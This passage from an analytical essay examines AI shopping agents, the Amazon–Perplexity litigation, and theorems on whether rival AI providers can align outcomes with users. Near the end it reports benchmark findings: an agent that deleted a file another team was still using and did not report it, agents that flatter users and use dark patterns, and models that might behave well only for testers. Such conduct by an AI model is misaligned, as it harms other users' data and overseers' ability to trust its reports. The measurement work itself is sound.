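Independent agents also need access to the shops. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop on Amazon.com for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before the browser's release that it would not allow this, and sued in November 2025. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, describes the core of the dispute as Perplexity's decision not to signal that an AI agent was active. With that signal, Amazon could have blocked the agent.

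Perplexity argued that Amazon was trying to suppress its shopping agent because the agent undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent off Amazon, but the appeals court put the order on hold and then overturned it on 4 August. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers and that the agent was only a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

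Amazon lost an injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent and asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). But the ruling concerned hacking laws, and Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026).

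Amazon soon relied on those terms. It began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rest on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). As of late September 2026, Perplexity had defeated the injunction, but the lawsuit and the dispute over Amazon's terms were unresolved.

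In *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as its reasons for blocking Muse. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says the agent can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages and so show people products without considering their shopping history. Bypassing those pages could make the recommendations worse, but it also means shoppers see fewer of the products Amazon wants to promote. An honest shop and an exploitative one could both have reasons to block an agent, so we can't tell from the block alone which reason matters most to Amazon.

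### What sellers could do if agents identified themselves

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves. This would help a shop deal with fraud, but the shop would also learn which customers are hard to exploit.

In the hotel example, guests with agents get a discount only because hotels can't recognise them. If every hotel could, competition would bring everyone's total to $100, and guests with agents would no longer save money by avoiding the add-ons. The companies in Huang and Xiao's simulation couldn't tell who had an assistant, so the savings might not survive in a market where agents have to identify themselves.

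A hotel could also block agents, so that their users have to book for themselves and may overlook the add-ons again. Competition limits this if other hotels accept agents and win those customers. The limit is weaker for a marketplace as large as Amazon, because an agent that can't shop there is less useful. If Amazon blocks an agent, many more customers may give up the agent than leave Amazon.

Companies that make shopping agents may end up agreeing on terms with shops. Google has announced a common standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, for dealings between AI services, merchants and payment companies. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Permission would make agents more reliable and less likely to be blocked suddenly. But a company that needs a shop's permission has a reason to avoid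 things that might offend the shop, such as cancelling preselected extras or sending customers to cheaper rivals.

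## Can rivalry between misaligned AI providers protect the user?

Amazon's assistant and an independent shopping agent may both give biased advice, but their biases probably differ, so someone who can consult both might do better than someone who has to trust one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes what is probably the strongest theoretical case for relying on markets to align AI. It proves that several companies, none of which wants exactly what the user wants, can leave the user about as well off as one perfectly aligned AI would.

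### How the game works

In the formal model, a user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the companies' AIs have more information about. Each company first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI replies to whatever the user says. Releasing a trained AI is one such commitment. The user knows all the rules, questions the AIs and then acts. Each company cares about the user's action, whichever AI the user consulted, and picks its rule accordingly. In equilibrium, no company can do better by changing only its own rule.

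Let *u* be the value of an action to the user and *U*ᵢ its value to company *i*. The main condition is that some weighted average of the companies' values comes close to the user's:

*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + a constant.

The weights can't be negative, and ε is the largest gap between the two sides. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug makers. Each AI favors better treatment but also its sponsor's drug. A sale for one maker is a lost sale for another, so the commercial interests cancel out in the average, leaving only the patient's interest.

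To prove this, suppose a company considers switching to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned company would use. In equilibrium no company gains from this switch, so the weighted average of the companies' gains is zero or less. That average is within 2ε of the user's gain, so a perfectly aligned AI couldn't improve the user's position by more than 2ε. The argument requires the user to make the same choice whichever company switches. This holds if the switch lets the user learn the best action, because it doesn't matter which company revealed it.

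Advisers with opposite biases protect the user only if they also respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a court where two thirds of defendants are guilty. Suppose each lawyer argues as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because an uninformed judge would convict everyone. The defence lawyer blurs the evidence so that the judge acquits half of the guilty along with the innocent. A prosecutor who took the defence into account would point out the guilty, and the judge would decide every case correctly.

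### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, which differ in how the user deals with the companies.

- **The user consults every model.** If a perfectly aligned model could lead the user to the best action, the user does at most 2ε worse than that in every equilibrium.
- **The user consults every model but chooses with some random error.** An aligned model now only has to give the user roughly correct estimates of what each action is worth. Collina and colleagues show that this is possible if the user's information and the AI's overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.
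- **The user tries out the models and then uses only the best one.** The user again does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model, and this result needs no assumption about how information is distributed.

The researchers also tested whether a weighted average of imperfect models can match a user's preferences. The target was people's average movie ratings in one test, and in another it was an AI's judgements of 1,000 ethical scenarios when told to answer like an ordinary person. For each test, they reworded a model's instructions to produce 100 imperfect versions of the target. The best weighted average had about 71% less squared error than the best single version for the movies, and 52% less for the ethical judgements.

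A simple average did poorly, and for movies it was worse than the best single version. The choice of weights therefore matters, but the theorems don't require anyone in the market to know the right ones. Collina and colleagues also compared nine language models' answers to opinion polls with those of real people. A weighted combination of the models again matched people better than any single model did.

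In simulations of the game in which the user picks one of up to six companies, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts. Going from one company to two significantly improved the user's outcome in most cases.

The conditions of these tests favour the theory, because the 100 versions differed mainly in wording and had no commercial interests. Collina and colleagues calculate how many companies would be enough if each aimed to serve the user's interests but erred at random. With ten possible actions and ten possible situations, it takes 415 companies to be 95% sure that ε is at most 0.1, on a scale where the user's value runs from 0 to 1. This bound is cautious, so fewer may be enough. But only a handful of companies make leading models, and they train them on similar data and user ratings, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

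### Interests that all the companies share

Suppose two AI companies each make a study app, and a student asks both companies' chatbots how to prepare for an exam. Each company values the student's benefit as much as its own earnings. A company earns 12 if the student uses its own app, 4 if the student uses the rival's, and nothing if the student works without an app. It earns from the rival's app because students who get used to studying with AI later buy more AI services from both companies.

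These earnings combine a shared interest *s*, worth 8 when the student uses either app, with a bias *b* towards the company's own product. For company A, *b* is +4 if the student uses its app and −4 if the student uses B's. The companies' values are then

*U*_A = *u* + *b* + *s* and *U*_B = *u* − *b* + *s*,

and their average is *u* + *s*. Averaging removes *b* but not *s*, and no other choice of weights removes *s* either.

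The table shows what each company gains from giving honest advice to a student who would otherwise use A's app.

| Honest advice | Student's gain | Company A's gain | Company B's gain | Who would give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use B's app | 3 | −5 | 11 | B |
| Use no app | 3 | −9 | −1 | Neither |
| Use no app | 6 | −6 | 2 | B |

When the student would gain only 3 by using no app, both companies can stay silent in equilibrium. Both giving the advice is also an equilibrium, because neither company can undo the effect of the other's advice, but both prefer silence. Rivalry guarantees that the student gets the advice only if the gain from using no app is more than 4.

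That threshold depends on how much the companies care about the student. If they weighted the student's benefit a tenth as much as their own earnings, the gain would have to exceed 40. If they gave it no weight, B would never speak up. The curse of debiasing arises the same way, because an honest firm gains nothing from the money its rival's customers save.

Competing AI companies share interests like this. Most gain when people use AI for longer or spend more on it, and those that sell advertising gain when people see more ads. Of the behaviours that Kran and colleagues measured, brand bias could cancel out because each company favours its own products, but encouraging a sense of friendship could not, since every company's models did it. Companies also share an interest in flattering users, because users like it. Even in the doctor example, the commercial interests cancel only if every patient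 needs one of the drugs. If some patients need none, those interests on average still favour prescribing something.

### Many users and personalised models

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers companies whose users want different things, and compares what happens when companies can tailor a model to each user with what happens when they have to release the same model to everyone. It assumes that each company's interests can be divided into a separate part for each user, and that a weighted combination of the companies' parts for a given user comes close to what that user wants. Under this assumption, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model if companies can tailor their models, but everyone can end up uninformed if they can't.

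For example, suppose two users would benefit from the same fact. Company 1 gains 1 if the first user learns it but loses 3 if the second does, while company 2 gains 1 if the second user learns it but loses 3 if the first does. A company that revealed the fact through a public model would gain 1 and lose 3, so both stay silent. If the companies can tailor their models to each user, company 1 tells the first user and company 2 tells the second.

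A stricter condition can protect users even when everyone gets the same model. It requires each company's interests to be close to a weighted combination of its users' interests. In tests on opinion surveys, this condition was harder to satisfy than the weaker one, with errors about 30–40% larger. The weaker condition fitted better with more models, but some groups remained harder to match than others. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest.

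This optimism about personalisation contrasts with Heidhues and Kőszegi's bank example, in which better customer data made everyone worse off. The results differ because users in the newer model recognise which AI serves them best, so companies have to compete for each user separately. When customers are naive, a company can instead fit its charges to each person's mistakes.

The guarantee also covers only information that all the companies in the aligned group have. If only one company knows how its model steers people, its rivals may be unable to reveal it.

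### Users who misjudge what they are getting

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their users draw correct conclusions from what the models tell them. Their second result allows for mistakes, but only random ones. The user chooses each option with a probability proportional to

*e*^(λ × estimated value),

where a higher λ means a more careful choice. The estimates are right on average, and the user sometimes picks a slightly worse option by chance.

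Exploitation depends on estimates that are wrong in a predictable direction. In the earlier numerical example, one firm advertises a price of 80 and adds a hidden fee of 30, while an honest firm with no markup charges 100. The table applies the formula to a buyer choosing between the two firms.

| Buyer | Chooses the honest firm if λ = 0.1 | Chooses the honest firm if λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees both full prices | 73% | 88% |
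| Overlooks the hidden charge | 12% | 2% |

More care helps the informed buyer but makes the naive buyer more likely to choose the wrong firm.

The result for users who consult every model can still hold when users make this kind of mistake. Its proof requires users to choose well once any company gives honest advice, and doesn't depend on what they believed before. Someone who overlooks a cancellation fee until a second chatbot mentions it would therefore be protected. The protection fails if the user doesn't ask a second chatbot, or if a more persuasive one talks them out of the honest answer. The version with random errors holds under similar conditions, provided that any errors remaining after honest advice are random.

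The result for users who pick a single company makes the weakest assumptions about information, but it is the most likely to fail when users are biased. Its proof assumes that a company can win the user by offering the most helpful model. A naive user may think the honest company's model is worse and never talk to it, so nobody corrects the mistake.

If we replace true value with perceived value throughout, the same proof shows that competition gives users whatever looks best to them. If hidden charges can reach 30, users may end up 30 worse off than they could have been, even if the companies' interests average out perfectly.

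The model also leaves out companies' ordinary wish to win customers, since its companies care only about what users do. Competing for customers would strengthen the pressure to be honest if users judged accurately, but otherwise it rewards whatever impresses them, as when El and Zou trained language models on the sales pitches that simulated shoppers preferred.

### Making hidden conduct comparable

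Independent tests could help most when users choose a company, by giving them a more accurate idea of what they will get. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A customer who saw only the freed space would think the agent had done its job.

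The cheating test covered 20 models in 25 scenarios. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but a model's developer doesn't always predict its rate. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

The cheating rate doesn't measure exploitation of consumers, and an agent that never cheats could still follow a shop's instructions to push expensive products. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on Gray Swan's separate benchmark for sycophancy and 30.7% on its benchmark for dark patterns.

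*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tests effects on users more directly, using 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, and publishes the results with an "AI Nutrition Label". The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 points in how often they showed helpful behaviour. People who choose a model by how helpful it seems could therefore miss the larger difference. The rankings also changed with the weight given to each measure, so a single overall score could mislead people whose priorities differ from the researchers'.

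### Whether buyers would respond to scores

Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have had a measurable effect on sales. Buyers can respond strongly to a ranking they see when choosing, as they did on Pricewatch. But sellers there moved costs into shipping when the ranking didn't count it. AI companies could similarly improve the behaviour a benchmark measures while exploiting users in ways it doesn't cover. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data. This makes it harder to prepare for the exact test but doesn't widen what the test covers.

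Suppose an honest company earns $20 a year per customer and could earn another $5 per customer by exploiting them. A bad score would make this unprofitable only if it drove away more than 20% of customers. If exploitation brought in just $1, losing 5% would be enough. Scores might deter less profitable exploitation more easily than more profitable exploitation, as long as the tests detect it and customers care enough to leave. Researchers could test whether customers respond to scores by comparing how use changed for models that scored unexpectedly well or badly.

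Businesses may respond sooner than consumers, because they buy more and can afford experts. An agent that cheats also harms the business that uses it, but an agent that exploits consumers may benefit that business. A benchmark could even help a shop find a model that steers customers well. Expert buyers protect consumers only if both groups want the same behaviour and get the same model. Personalisation weakens this protection, since a model could behave well for a company's experts, or for testers, and differently for everyone else. Testers would need to use ordinary accounts and test models with the private instructions that shops give those models.

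Certification, like the transparency badge in Huang and Xiao's simulation, can make test results easier to use. But a certifier has to decide which behaviour matters and how much of it is acceptable, and the certifier has a reason to be lenient if the companies pay for certification.

Liability can help even if users never look at a score, because it reduces what companies gain from staying silent. In the study-app example, when the student would gain 3 by using no app, company A loses 9 by saying so and company B loses only 1. If B expected to pay a little more than 1 in damages for staying silent, it would give the advice, and A could no longer keep the student uninformed. Rivalry reduces the penalty needed, because the penalty only has to be large enough to persuade the company with the least to lose. If one harmed student in ten could prove their case, damages of a little over 10 would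 be enough. A student who paid for a useless app could prove their case more easily than someone who spent too many evenings with an AI companion.
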